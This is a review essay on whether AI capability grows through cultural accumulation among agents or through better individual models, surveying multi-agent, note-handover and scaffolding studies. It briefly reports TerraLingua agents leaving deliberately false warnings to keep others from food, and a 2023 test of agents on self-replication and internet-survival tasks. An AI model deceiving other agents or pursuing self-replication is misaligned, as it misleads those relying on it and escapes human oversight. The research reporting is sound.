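In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which help people use what other people know, and argue that it is a mistake to think of the models as intelligent agents. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is indirectly drawing on the work of thousands of earlier job applicants. Shalizi (2025), one of the four co-authors, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass between people.

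This view suggests that the main gains from AI will be in what people can do with it. These gains could still be sudden, because the knowledge already exists. A person who gets access to a language model is like a small, isolated group that meets a much larger one. But access to existing knowledge is a one-off gain, and further progress depends on someone discovering something new.

Farrell and colleagues write that "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation". They say that people can test beliefs against the world, revise them and choose new goals, but that large models cannot. Their point about innovation matches Muthukrishna's simulations. If AI systems cannot discover anything themselves, sharing memory among them will only spread what humans already know.

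Their claim that scaling won't turn models into agents has held up less well. They describe the difference between models and agents as fundamental and cite models' tendency to make things up. That tendency shows that models were unreliable in early 2025, but not that they had to remain so. A year later, one of the four, James Evans, was writing about AI agents that copy themselves and divide up work.

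In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Farrell and Shalizi extend the comparison with markets and bureaucracies by arguing that the "Singularity", the supposed moment when AI transforms the human condition, began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. Markets and bureaucracies had already let people solve problems together on a scale that no individual could understand. So collective power has grown greatly before without better brains, but the effects took generations to appear.

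### Explosions in social organisation

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) use the cultural account to predict dramatic change. They argue that earlier "intelligence explosions" came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't need to understand the economy, because the accounting system as a whole achieved more than he could. They expect the next explosion to come from large numbers of people and AI agents working together.

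Unlike the members of a human group, agents can copy themselves. An agent with a difficult task can give each copy a different part and combine the results, and a copy that gets stuck can do the same. Evans and colleagues therefore want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents, with defined roles like those in a courtroom, as into the agents themselves.

They also report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a conversation between different points of view as they work. Models began to do this more when training rewarded them only for correct answers, and encouraging this behaviour made them more accurate. This makes the two accounts harder to tell apart. The model itself improved, which fits the raw-cognition account, but it did so by imitating a group.

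Their history fits writing and industry, but for earlier steps nobody can separate the effects of social organisation from those of growing brains. So the record doesn't show that social organisation produces an explosion regardless of individual ability.

### What happens when agents multiply

In a 2025 interview, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast asked Henrich about much the same idea. If a collective brain depends on how many minds it contains and how well they are connected, AI could have an enormous one, because developers can copy a trained AI without teaching each copy, and future AIs might exchange what they know directly. The host wondered whether this could be as big a step as the one from apes to humans.

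Henrich agreed that AI could expand the collective brain, but he said that many human inventions began as copying mistakes or chance meetings, and that perfect copying would remove the mistakes. He also worried that a population of AIs might be too uniform, and that a method copied exactly for ten years could stop working as the world changed. He said that keeping many different versions would help.

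His own 2004 formula shows why variety matters. If digital copying reduces the copying loss, α, to zero, and β, the spread of learners' results, is 1, a thousand agents improve by about 7.5 units per round and a million by about 14.4. A thousandfold increase in agents therefore less than doubles the gain. If the million agents are so alike that β falls to 0.5, they improve by about 7.2 units, slightly less than the thousand more varied agents.

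Henrich's formula is only a rough guide here, because he designed it for human crafts. It also assumes that learners can identify the best result. Agents can do this easily when making a program run faster, but it is much harder when they are writing business advice.

The formula also doesn't specify how long a round takes. Agents can copy a file in seconds, which would allow thousands of rounds a year, but they also have to discover something worth copying and check that it works. If that requires a chemistry experiment, adding agents may leave more of them waiting for the laboratory. Even in purely digital work, agents don't always build on what others have done. *TerraLingua* (2026) reports that cumulative culture can arise among language-model agents under some conditions but is not inevitable.

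### When culture needs a capable learner

Culture might also be of little use below some level of individual ability. One commenter who agrees with Pope about human evolution still expects a jump in AI for this reason. Past some level of understanding, everything a model has read might suddenly become much more useful, because the model could tell good sources from bad ones and build one insight on another. The commenter compares two pupils who score 95% and 100% on a school test. The second is slightly more curious and slightly better at judging what to read, and by the end of university the gap between them is enormous.

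The gap between the pupils grows over many years, so it is a better example of compounding than of a sudden jump. A threshold is easier to see when agents build on one another's results. Suppose an agent's work depends on 20 earlier results, all of which have to be right. If each result has a 90% chance of being right, and errors are independent, all 20 are right only 12% of the time. That figure rises to 36% if each result has a 95% chance of being right, and to 82% if each has a 99% chance. A modest improvement in the reliability of each result could therefore turn a store of results that agents usually can't safely build on into one that they usually can.

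*Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (2025) offers some support for the idea that individual ability and culture multiply each other. In its simulations, culture accumulated faster when individuals could use what they had learned to predict which new combinations made sense. Ngo considered a similar explanation for why other animals lack advanced culture.

Another commenter replied that developers could smooth out such a jump by using earlier models to select training data for later ones. A model that was only fairly good at recognising reliable sources would already provide part of the benefit. This is plausible for training data, but it doesn't help with notes that agents write after training.

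### Predictions for four cases

The table separates four possibilities about what matters most for AI. It assumes that developers change one thing at a time. A dagger (†) marks an inference from the case that none of the writers discussed so far has made in that form.

| Case | Fixed model, better scaffold | Better model, fixed scaffold | More agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cognition dominates | Modest gains that soon level off† | Large gains on most tasks, perhaps abrupt | Little gain on hard problems |
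| Culture dominates, and AI has already absorbed it | Small gains, unless the scaffold supplies knowledge that was missing from training† | Steady gains from better use of much the same knowledge | More work done, but few new abilities |
| Culture dominates, but agents don't yet keep and share their own discoveries | A jump if useful records already exist, then growth as agents add to them† | Steady gains, but each run still repeats earlier discoveries† | Little gain without sharing†, large gains once agents can build on one another's work |
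| Culture pays only above a threshold of individual ability | Little or no gain for a weak model, a large gain for a strong one† | A jump near the threshold, if there is shared knowledge to use | More errors below the threshold†, faster accumulation above it† |

If raw cognition dominates, improving individual models should help more than adding agents, and model quality could rise abruptly, as Yudkowsky thinks. A scaffold should remove some obstacles but can't supply insights the model lacks.

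If AI has already absorbed the culture that matters, as the forum post argues, then the big gain came during training and won't recur. A scaffold can still help with knowledge that was never on the internet, such as how the shop in the earlier example records refunds. Running more agents would add more of the easily copied workers that the other forum commenter expects.

If agents don't yet keep their discoveries, the size of the first gain depends on what people have saved. Suppose a company has stored records of a million agent runs and then gives its agents a good way to search them. The agents could improve within days because the knowledge already exists, so the stored records are an overhang. If the company had deleted the records, there would be no overhang, even though its past agents had learned the same things. Its agents would start to improve faster than before, but only as they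 made new discoveries.

The threshold case is the hardest to anticipate. A developer who tests shared memory on a weak model may find that it does nothing and abandon it. The same shared memory could suddenly become very useful with a later, stronger model, and people might attribute the whole gain to the model.

### Telling the cases apart

The most useful experiment would give a weak and a strong model the same tasks, both with and without shared notes from other agents' runs. If the notes raised the weak model from 30% to 50% and the strong one from 60% to 80%, sharing would help at both levels of ability. If the weak model stayed at 30% and the strong one rose from 60% to 85%, that would suggest that a model must reach some threshold of ability before sharing helps.

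If both improved by only two or three points, either raw cognition matters most or the models already knew what was in the notes. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by choosing tasks that depend on facts too recent or private to be in the training data.

A scaffold can improve a model's performance without supporting the cultural-intelligence hypothesis. A calculator or ten attempts at a problem may help a model a lot, but they would also help an intelligent person working alone. A more informative test would compare agents that read other agents' notes with agents that use the same amount of computing power working alone. The notes might still help only by reminding an agent to plan carefully, so notes from unrelated tasks would be worth testing too.

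Scores can also exaggerate how sudden a gain is. If a task has ten steps and an agent must get them all right, raising its success rate per step from 80% to 95% raises its overall success rate from about 11% to 60%. A small improvement in the model or the scaffold could cause that jump, so the jump alone wouldn't favour any of the four cases over the others.

Developers may also train their next model on what agents discovered while using the last one. A rise in scores would then look like the result of a better model, even though shared discoveries produced part of it. To test the predictions fairly, researchers would need to know where the training data came from or use the same model throughout.

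## Experiments with populations of AI agents

Researchers have begun to use chains, teams and small artificial societies of language models to test how much AI agents gain by building on one another's work. Many of these studies report that groups do better than single agents. But a group usually uses more computation, so for each result we need to ask whether one agent could have done as well with the same amount.

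### The equal-computation control

Suppose five copies of a model debate a question for three rounds and then vote. That takes 15 model calls, and in the later rounds each copy also reads what the others wrote. If the team beats a single answer, the gain could come from the debate or from the extra computation. Taking the most common of many independent answers also raises accuracy, even though no agent learns from another. An equal-computation control therefore gives a single agent, or several agents that never communicate, as much computation as the team.

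Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, applied this idea to nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single answer and the study also reported a vote among independent answers. In 53 of these, the team did not beat the vote. The team was not ahead in 74% of 474 comparisons with votes or matched budgets. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures don't show how often teams fail in general.

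Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on difficult multiple-choice questions. The debaters got 56.7% right. A vote among 16 independent answers got about 58.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but the vote used almost 30% less text. All five debaters ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

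In a simple model, discussion can make a team less accurate. Suppose that in each round of discussion, a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability 0.3, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability 0.1. Accuracy then moves towards 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, wherever it starts. A team that begins at 60% rises to 66% after one round, but a team that begins at 90% falls to 84%. If a reliable outside test blocks every switch to a wrong answer, the limit becomes 100%.

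Sajjadi Mohammadabadi expects communication to help when there is an outside test, when agents hold different information, or when different models make different mistakes. But agents with different information still have to share it. In another task, five agents each saw part of the evidence, and after debating they reached the right answer 18% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A single agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time.

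Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that single agents match or beat teams when both do the same amount of reasoning. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent can't make good use of all the text it is given.

Work that divides into parts may suit teams better. In *WybeCoder* (2026), agents split a programming job into smaller goals and shared their progress. Giving one team more computation worked better than starting a second, independent team until the budget reached about 1,200 model calls. For sequential agents, the threshold was about 22 calls. This shows that the team could make good use of more computation than sequential agents could, but not that it beat a single agent at every budget. Sunehag (2026) adds in *From Grind to Grasp* that a collective can outperform its members and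 still need more total work than one system with their combined resources, partly because organising the group takes work.

### Generations compared with one long lifetime

Most of those comparisons test teams that answer only one question. Cumulative culture develops over generations, so a fairer baseline is a single learner with as much experience as all the generations combined.

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, using small reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. The agents had to memorise a sequence, visit goals in the right order or find a short route between cities. Each new agent could watch the best agent of the previous generation, but less and less often, until it had to act alone.

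The later generations generally beat a single agent with the same total experience. When each generation was a complete training run, agents on the sequence task needed only one round of inheritance to beat a learner trained for as long as five generations. Agents on the route task needed two rounds, and further generations brought less improvement.

Part of this benefit may have come from starting afresh. A single learner tends to settle too early on what it learned first. Resetting part of its network also helped, although combining resets with inheritance worked best. The comparison also counts the experience of only one line of teachers and pupils. Each generation contained several learners, and only the best became a teacher, so the total computation may have been higher than the matched figure reflects.

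In the sequence task, agents did worse if they trained with demonstrators that were too accurate, apparently because the agents copied too much and explored too little. This fits Henrich's worry that perfect copying could leave a population of AIs with too little variety.

In *Language and Experience* (2025), each agent had two lives in a video game and then wrote advice for the next agent. Performance generally rose over ten generations, but in two of the ten games, later agents sometimes did worse than earlier ones. In one of those two, a single wrong push could make further progress impossible.

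*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which AI agents played a game about giving to others. The more successful half of each generation survived and advised newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o and did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5. The experiment had no comparison group without selection, so some of these trends could reflect the kind of strategy each model tends to write anyway.

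### What a note leaves out

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much knowledge language-model agents lose when they pass it on. The study used 56 small text games with hidden rules. The rules of each game fit into 300 characters. An agent could score up to five marks in each life. The starting situation changed every time, so only knowledge of the rules was worth passing on.

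In one arrangement, a single agent played eight lives and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. The table gives the average marks. For these two arrangements, the averages cover only lives five to eight. DeepSeek played 31 of the 56 games, and the other models played all of them.

| Model | One life, no help | Chain of eight agents | One agent with eight lives | Told the rules |
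|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 |

The chain did worse than a single agent with every model. After eight generations, it had reached the level a single agent reached after about two and a half to four lives. Depending on the model, the chain lost between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from its history.

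Liu then changed one thing at a time to find the cause of the loss. When each new agent received the complete record of earlier lives, it did about as well as the agent that had lived them, so replacing the agent did not cause the loss. In another version, the writer of each note could read the full record, but the next agent still received only 300 characters. On the ten games where each model had lost most, this recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Most of that loss therefore came from basing each note on the previous one.

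Suppose a button works only when a lamp is lit. One agent presses it with the lamp off and fails, and a later agent presses it with the lamp on and succeeds. Anyone who could compare the two attempts might see the rule. But if the first agent didn't think the lamp was worth mentioning, its successors can't make the comparison.

Telling agents to record their evidence or keep a list of open questions helped little, but longer notes did help. On its ten worst games, GPT-6.1 Sol's chain scored 1.65 with 300-character notes and 3.83 with 1,500-character notes, probably because a longer note has room for observations that no agent has explained yet.

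The notes also show how the chain's knowledge levels off. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a correct fact survived into the next note 89% of the time, so it would last about nine handovers on average. A missing fact appeared in the next note 14% of the time. If we ignore wrong statements, gains and losses balance when the note contains 0.14/(0.14 + 0.11), or 56%, of the facts. The actual notes stopped improving at about 50%, although the chains' scores were still rising in the eighth life. Wrong statements were fairly rare (about 6% of facts in late notes), but the next agent repeated them 60% of the time and corrected them 16% of the time.

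As models improve, the losses move to harder games. GPT-6.1 Sol's chain lost almost nothing in games that the single agent solved within two lives, but about one mark in games that the single agent needed more than four lives to solve or never solved.

The two arrangements had equal experience, but the single agent probably used more computation because it had a growing history to read. The chain might look better if the two were compared by computation instead. In an earlier experiment, chains of people who left messages about unfamiliar video games did about as well as individuals with unlimited lives. But those players didn't face a new starting situation each time, so the result doesn't show that people are better than models at handovers.

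### How much of the gain comes from sharing

If agents repeat most of the errors they inherit, checking knowledge before sharing it should help. Zhuang (2025) did this in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* with a system called POLIS, which used four small models of 1 to 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

In each round, POLIS generates problems near the limit of what the group can solve, and every model proposes solutions. The other three models check each solution and discard it unless they all accept it. The group ranks the accepted solutions for qualities such as clarity, and the best ones enter a shared memory. After 1,024 accepted solutions, POLIS trains each model on that memory.

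A group of weak checkers can filter out most wrong solutions if it accepts only those that every checker approves. Suppose half the proposed solutions are right, and each checker accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. With one checker, 75% of the accepted solutions are right. With three checkers whose mistakes are independent, about 96% are right, but the group also rejects 27% of the right solutions. If the checkers all make the same mistakes, extra checkers add little. That may be why a mixed group improved faster and reached a higher plateau than groups of similarly sized models.

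The models gained between 8.8 and 18.9 points on average across four tests of mathematics and science. The table compares the average accuracy of all four models before and after Zhuang removed parts of the system.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original models | 41.5% |
| Best method that trained each model separately | 50.4% |
| Full POLIS | 54.8% |
| POLIS without shared memory | 49.6% |
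| POLIS without ranking | 47.8% |
| POLIS without retraining | 45.5% |
| POLIS without peer checking | 37.8% |

Without peer checking, the models ended up worse than they started, so unfiltered sharing can do harm, at least when models also train on what they share.

POLIS retrains its models, so its results don't isolate the effect of a better scaffold. The version without retraining comes closer to doing so, and it gained only 4 points. The full system beat separate training by only 4.4 points, and part of that lead may come from extra computation, because one solution from each model requires 12 checks and the comparison does not equalise computation. The two smaller models gained about 16 and 19 points and the two larger ones about 10 and 9, so it's unclear how much today's far stronger models would benefit.

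CASCADE, an agent system for chemistry and materials science, can store working solutions as reusable skills, but its best-known result comes from a test with all its memory tools switched off. In that test, reported in *CASCADE* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the system used GPT-5 and succeeded 93.3% of the time on 116 research tasks, compared with 35.4% for a version that wrote and ran code once. A simpler scaffold with web search and debugging reached 89.7%.

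Repeated attempts alone don't explain the gain. With three attempts at each task, the basic version solved only 53% of the tasks at least once, even though its attempts took about 720 seconds in total, compared with 588 for CASCADE. Web search gives an agent access to what people have already written, so part of the gain may come from human culture rather than from anything the agents discovered.

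CASCADE did use stored skills in a separate case study. People corrected it while it calculated the voltage of a battery material, and it saved what it had learned. In a later conversation, it used those notes to extend the calculation to four simulation models. This shows stored skills can be useful, but the study doesn't measure how much they helped or follow a series of agents that each improved on the last.

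### Inventing a language and learning one

*GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) studied whether newcomers can inherit what earlier agents invented. Two agents had to treat a fictional alien. One could see the symptoms and act, while the other knew the treatments. Each character they sent used one second of the available time.

The agents kept to English when they had 2,000 seconds per round, but GPT 5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 developed compact codes when they had only 150 seconds and could discuss their mistakes between rounds. In one run, "@L12gA" meant that the agent should sound a gentle tone near all six faces of the alien for 12 seconds, starting from the left. Even with discussion, these models failed in most cases under the 150-second limit.

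Two weaker open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, stayed close to English and never succeeded within 150 seconds. They also did poorly on the basic task, succeeding in 31% of rounds with ample time, compared with 92% for the stronger models.

The researchers then replaced one member of each pair, successful or not, with a newcomer. The newcomer could see up to ten earlier rounds, but not the discussions in which the agents had defined their code. Newcomers did better when they had seen more rounds, and they sometimes asked what a symbol meant. Some codes were much easier to pass on than others. One GPT 5.4 code worked 85% of the time for the original pair and 97% of the time with a newcomer, while one Opus 4.7 code fell from 94% to 55%.

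Llama had failed to invent codes itself, but it could partly learn the ones Sonnet had invented, although it did much worse than stronger newcomers. Similarly, the chimpanzees that learned to open the Zambian puzzle box learned from others what they had failed to work out themselves.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the ingredients for cumulative culture. But they replaced an agent only once in each run, too few times to show whether a code keeps improving or accumulates errors as agents pass it on. An equal-computation control makes little sense here, because one agent with all the information wouldn't need a code.

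### Agent societies that last or collapse

In *TerraLingua*, language-model agents lived on a grid where they had to find food. They could also reproduce, send messages and leave texts for others to read, edit or destroy. Each agent lived for at most 100 steps, so knowledge could outlast that only if agents passed it on. Runs began with 20 agents and lasted up to 3,000 steps. The table shows averages over five runs for six of the eight conditions.

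| Condition | Steps before the population died out or the run ended | Texts written per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with scarce food | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| No suggested motivation | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Encouragement to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |
| Access to the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Plentiful food and access to the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |
| Agents could not read existing texts | 2,251 | 3.3 |

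Agents encouraged to be creative wrote the most, but they neglected food and reproduction, and their populations barely outlasted a single lifetime. Populations with plentiful food also collapsed. Their agents saw more of their recent history, and seeing more history was associated with shorter survival even when food was scarce, perhaps because the model had more to process.

The populations that could not read existing shared texts lasted longest, even though agents cooperated more when they could read them. The differences in survival are uncertain because each condition had five runs and results varied widely between runs.

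A separate language model examined the logs and found texts that built on earlier ones. In one series, notes about first meetings led to proposals for sharing energy and then to a detailed set of rules. This is a kind of accumulation, but longer plans aren't necessarily better. The survival figures give no evidence that these plans made later agents more capable than a single agent given the same amount of computation. Some texts were deliberately false. One agent left a warning that food was scarce in the south to keep others away.

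### How errors spread

Honest mistakes can spread through shared memory too. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) finds that agents relying only on a shared memory almost always repeat a false belief if nothing in the memory contradicts it. When one agent writes the belief down again, agents that read it later may mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

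Group influence can cause a model to get questions wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026), GPT-5's error rate rose from 17.6% without group influence to 41.6% in one group setting.

An agent's own notes can mislead it as well. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that kept notes during 30 hours of play. Some performed worse at the end than when they began. One had recorded that it should build towers by throwing blocks rather than placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers removed this belief from its notes. Different agents had recorded different false beliefs, so comparing notes might have exposed some of them.

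### What the results say about the four cases

If raw cognition dominates, as one case in the table of predictions assumes, better notes should help a fixed model only modestly. In Liu's games, inherited notes nearly doubled GPT-6.1 Sol's score, but Liu designed the games so that success depended on knowing a few invented rules. On ordinary test questions, where every agent has the same information, teams have done little better than a vote. We should also expect this difference if models have already absorbed most of the relevant culture, because their training data could not have contained Liu's rules.

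The handover study best fits the case in which culture matters but agents don't yet keep and share their discoveries. In that case, capability should jump when agents receive a useful record and grow more slowly when they have to create one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate rose immediately from 0.6% to 95.8% when its agents received the designer's statement of the rules. When they had to write their own notes, they improved gradually and reached the goal in only 6% of the later lives.

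The evidence for a threshold of individual ability is more mixed. In Liu's study, inherited notes added 1.8 to 1.9 marks for the two strongest models and 0.6 to 1.0 for the other four. Six models are too few to show whether the benefit rises steadily with ability or jumps at some point. All six did well when someone told them the rules, so the weaker models mainly had trouble producing useful knowledge, not using it. Llama's partial success with Sonnet's codes also suggests this. A few strong models might therefore make discoveries that many cheaper ones could use.

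Cook's small reinforcement-learning agents come closest to beating a single learner on equal terms. The language-model chains in Liu's study did not beat a single agent, but that agent could remember all eight lives. No agent can remember thousands of lives, so shared memory should matter more in projects too long for one agent to remember, such as the real research that agent teams now do.

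## Measured gains from tools, scaffolding and agent teams

Developers have been adding tools and scaffolds to language models for years, so there is some evidence of how much these can improve a model without larger-scale retraining. The early measurements come from exam-style tests, and the latest from mathematics and AI research. Few change only one thing at a time, so it is hard to tell whether a gain came from the scaffold or the model.

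### Gains expressed as training computation

Ten extra points on a mathematics test may be worth much more or much less than ten on a general-knowledge test. To compare such gains, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much more training computation would produce the same improvement. If a model with a web browser scores as well as a model without one that took five times as much computation to train, the browser has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5.

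They used published results instead of running their own experiments, and looked for cases where a smaller model with some addition beat a larger model without it. Such a comparison usually gives only a lower limit on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a fairly small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 20-fold. On translation the gain was about zero, even though one of Toolformer's tools was a translator.

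| Addition | Equivalent increase in training computation | Extra training | Cost per use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 times on one set of language tests, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | About 9 times on a mathematics test | None | Up to 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that tries, tests and revises | Over 10 times on programming problems | None | About 80 times |
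| Toolformer's tools | Over 20 times on some tests, none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Looking up similar text in a database | 43 times on one collection of text, almost none on two others | Under 3.3% | Up to 1.1 times |
| A trained checker that picks from 100 answers | Over 26 times on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Solved examples, step-by-step reasoning and LATS leave the model unchanged. The other additions need a little more training, so they are not purely scaffolds, but they barely change the model's scale.

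These large gains need some discounting. Extra training tends to improve a model at nearly everything, while a calculator improves its arithmetic. A tool that matches a twentyfold increase in training on one test is therefore not as useful overall as that much extra training. Some of the gains also come from doing far more work on each question. LATS improved performance as much as at least a tenfold increase in training would, but each answer cost about 80 times as much.

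The measure can't be applied to some tasks. One agent in the survey used GPT-4 to look up a chemical synthesis, write code for a liquid-handling robot and run the experiment. A language model alone can't do this, however large it is, because it only produces text. Adding the scaffold makes the task possible in one step, and no amount of extra training would do the same.

Gains from these additions can be more sudden because the additions cost so little. Training GPT-4 took about $50 million of computing. Some of the additions needed less than 0.01% of a model's original training computation, which for GPT-4 would be at most about $5,000. Someone outside the lab that made a model can therefore find the next improvement, perhaps after the model already has millions of users.

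### Whether scaffolds help stronger models more

In the threshold case set out earlier, a strong model should gain much more from the same scaffold than a weak one would. If stronger models already have the knowledge or skill that a scaffold supplies, the benefit should shrink as models improve.

The 2023 results offer some support for a threshold. Solved examples helped large versions of GPT-3 a lot but small versions only a little. Step-by-step reasoning also usually helped larger models more. But when Davidson and colleagues repeated their estimate for step-by-step reasoning with more recent models, the gains were smaller, perhaps because those models had already learned to reason that way without being asked. If so, a scaffold could help most when a model is capable enough to use it but still needs it.

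This would make a single comparison misleading. A scaffold would appear to help the better model more if tested on a weak model and a middling one, but less if tested on a middling model and a strong one.

Liu tested every model in every condition of text games in which agents could inherit notes about hidden rules, so the effects of the notes and the model can be measured both separately and together. Without notes, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.91 marks more than GPT-5.6 Luna. Inherited notes added 0.64 marks for Luna. If the two effects were independent, Astra with notes should have beaten Luna without them by about 1.55 marks, but the difference was much larger, at 2.82. When Liu told the agents the rules, though, Luna gained 3.31 marks and Astra only 2.78, partly because Astra was almost at the maximum of five. Which model benefits more depends on whether the agents have to discover the rules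 or are given them in full.

The choice of scale can also create an apparent interaction between a scaffold and a model's ability. Suppose a scaffold doubles every model's odds of success. A model that succeeds 5% of the time rises to about 10%, and one that succeeds 50% of the time rises to 67%. The stronger model gains 17 points and the weaker one about 5, even though the odds doubled for both. An apparent threshold is more convincing if the weak model gains nothing.

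Scaffolds can sometimes make up for a weaker model. In 2023, GPT-3.5 with the LATS scaffold solved more programming problems than GPT-4 did with only a few examples in its prompt. But extra effort does not always make up for a weaker model. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5 on FrontierCode, a test of realistic programming work. Users can set how much effort these models put into a task, and Fable 5 at medium effort did better than every other model at any effort level. On the hardest problems, with effort set very high, it scored 29.3%, compared with 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5.

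That fits the raw-cognition account, because more thinking time could not make up for a weaker model. But a good scaffold can give a model information that it could not get by thinking longer, as LATS did by letting the model run its code and learn from the failures. The 2023 comparison did not give GPT-4 the same scaffold, so it shows that a scaffold can improve performance more than a new generation of models does, but not that the difference between models disappears.

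Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, began with the idea that agents should run for hours at a time. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, models could not sustain this in the company's first year, and Silas Alberti of Cognition credits Fable 5 with making the full version of the idea viable. He counts the model among a few real step changes, which come about once a year. Anthropic sells the model and published this customer story on its own website, but the account is what one would expect if long-running agents are useful only above some level of reliability.

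### Memories and skill libraries

A scaffold that stores knowledge is more directly relevant to the cultural-intelligence hypothesis than a calculator is. An early example is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. When it works out how to do something, it writes the method as a short program and saves it in a library. Later programs can call earlier ones, so a program for a complicated task consists mostly of solutions to simpler ones.

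Davidson and colleagues review results in which Voyager obtained more kinds of item than previous agents in the same number of steps and generalised better to new tasks. This is a modest form of accumulation, since each skill makes the next one easier to learn. But Voyager also had a system for choosing tasks suited to its current ability, which could explain some of its lead. It was also a single agent learning from its own experience, so its gains are closer to those of individual practice than to those of culture.

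Reflexion, another agent in the same survey, keeps a simpler record. After a failed attempt, the model receives a description of what it did and what happened, writes down how it could have done better, and reads that note before trying again. This method considerably improved GPT-4's results on several kinds of test. Here too, the lesson stays with the agent that learned it, and it concerns the same task.

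Using the database in the table is closer to learning from others. It stores many passages that people wrote, and the model retrieves the ones most similar to the text it is working on. With the database, a model with 172 million parameters predicted one collection of text better than a model with 7.5 billion did without it. On two other collections, the database made almost no difference. A store of other people's knowledge seems to help a great deal, but only when it contains something relevant.

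Early agents were still limited by their models, even with memory and tools. In 2023, researchers tested four agent designs on tasks that an AI would have to do to copy itself and survive on the internet. The agents could generally do the easiest tasks, such as finding a password in a set of files, but none could do the harder ones, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet.

### How agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem

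A much larger test of shared knowledge came in August 2026. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Mathematicians had since been working to formalise it, which means writing out every step in a language that a computer can check, and they expected this to take years. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents running its model Claude did it in 11 days.

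The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved the project to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng and others at Columbia University designed. DAPLab (2026), the laboratory behind Prove2Me, describes the platform's key idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs.

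An agent that could not prove a statement could split it into smaller ones and add them to the tree. Other agents could then look up which unproved statements were ready to work on. The platform kept statements and proofs in separate files, so agents could work at the same time without overwriting one another. It also gave each statement a description in ordinary language, which let agents search for results to reuse.

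By the end the agents had proved about 30,300 theorems, and 29,500 of them went into the final proof. The work was cumulative, because later agents depended on thousands of results they had not produced. This was possible only because the proof-checking language, Lean, checked each theorem and rejected any proof with a gap. Without that check, even if every theorem had an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all 29,500 were right would be less than one in a trillion.

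In the models of cultural evolution, such a checker affects transmission fidelity. It keeps false results out of the store, so agents don't have to judge one another's reliability. The agents in Liu's games had no such protection when they inherited a note, and few other kinds of work have it.

The platform may also have required the kind of cooperation that agents are good at. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle when they have to treat one another as lasting colleagues with their own goals. On the platform, an agent can take an unproved statement from the tree and return a proof without needing to know who asked for it.

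The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof that three mathematicians had already written up, and they started from Mathlib, a large library of formalised mathematics. Peng, who by then worked at Anthropic, occasionally told them what to prove next. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London holds a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard thinks we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. The agents converted a human proof into another form rather than discovering one.

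The change of platform is the best candidate for a large gain from a scaffold alone, but Anthropic does not specify whether the failed attempts used the same model. The successful team also started with work from those attempts, which supplied about 7% of the substantive lines in the finished proof.

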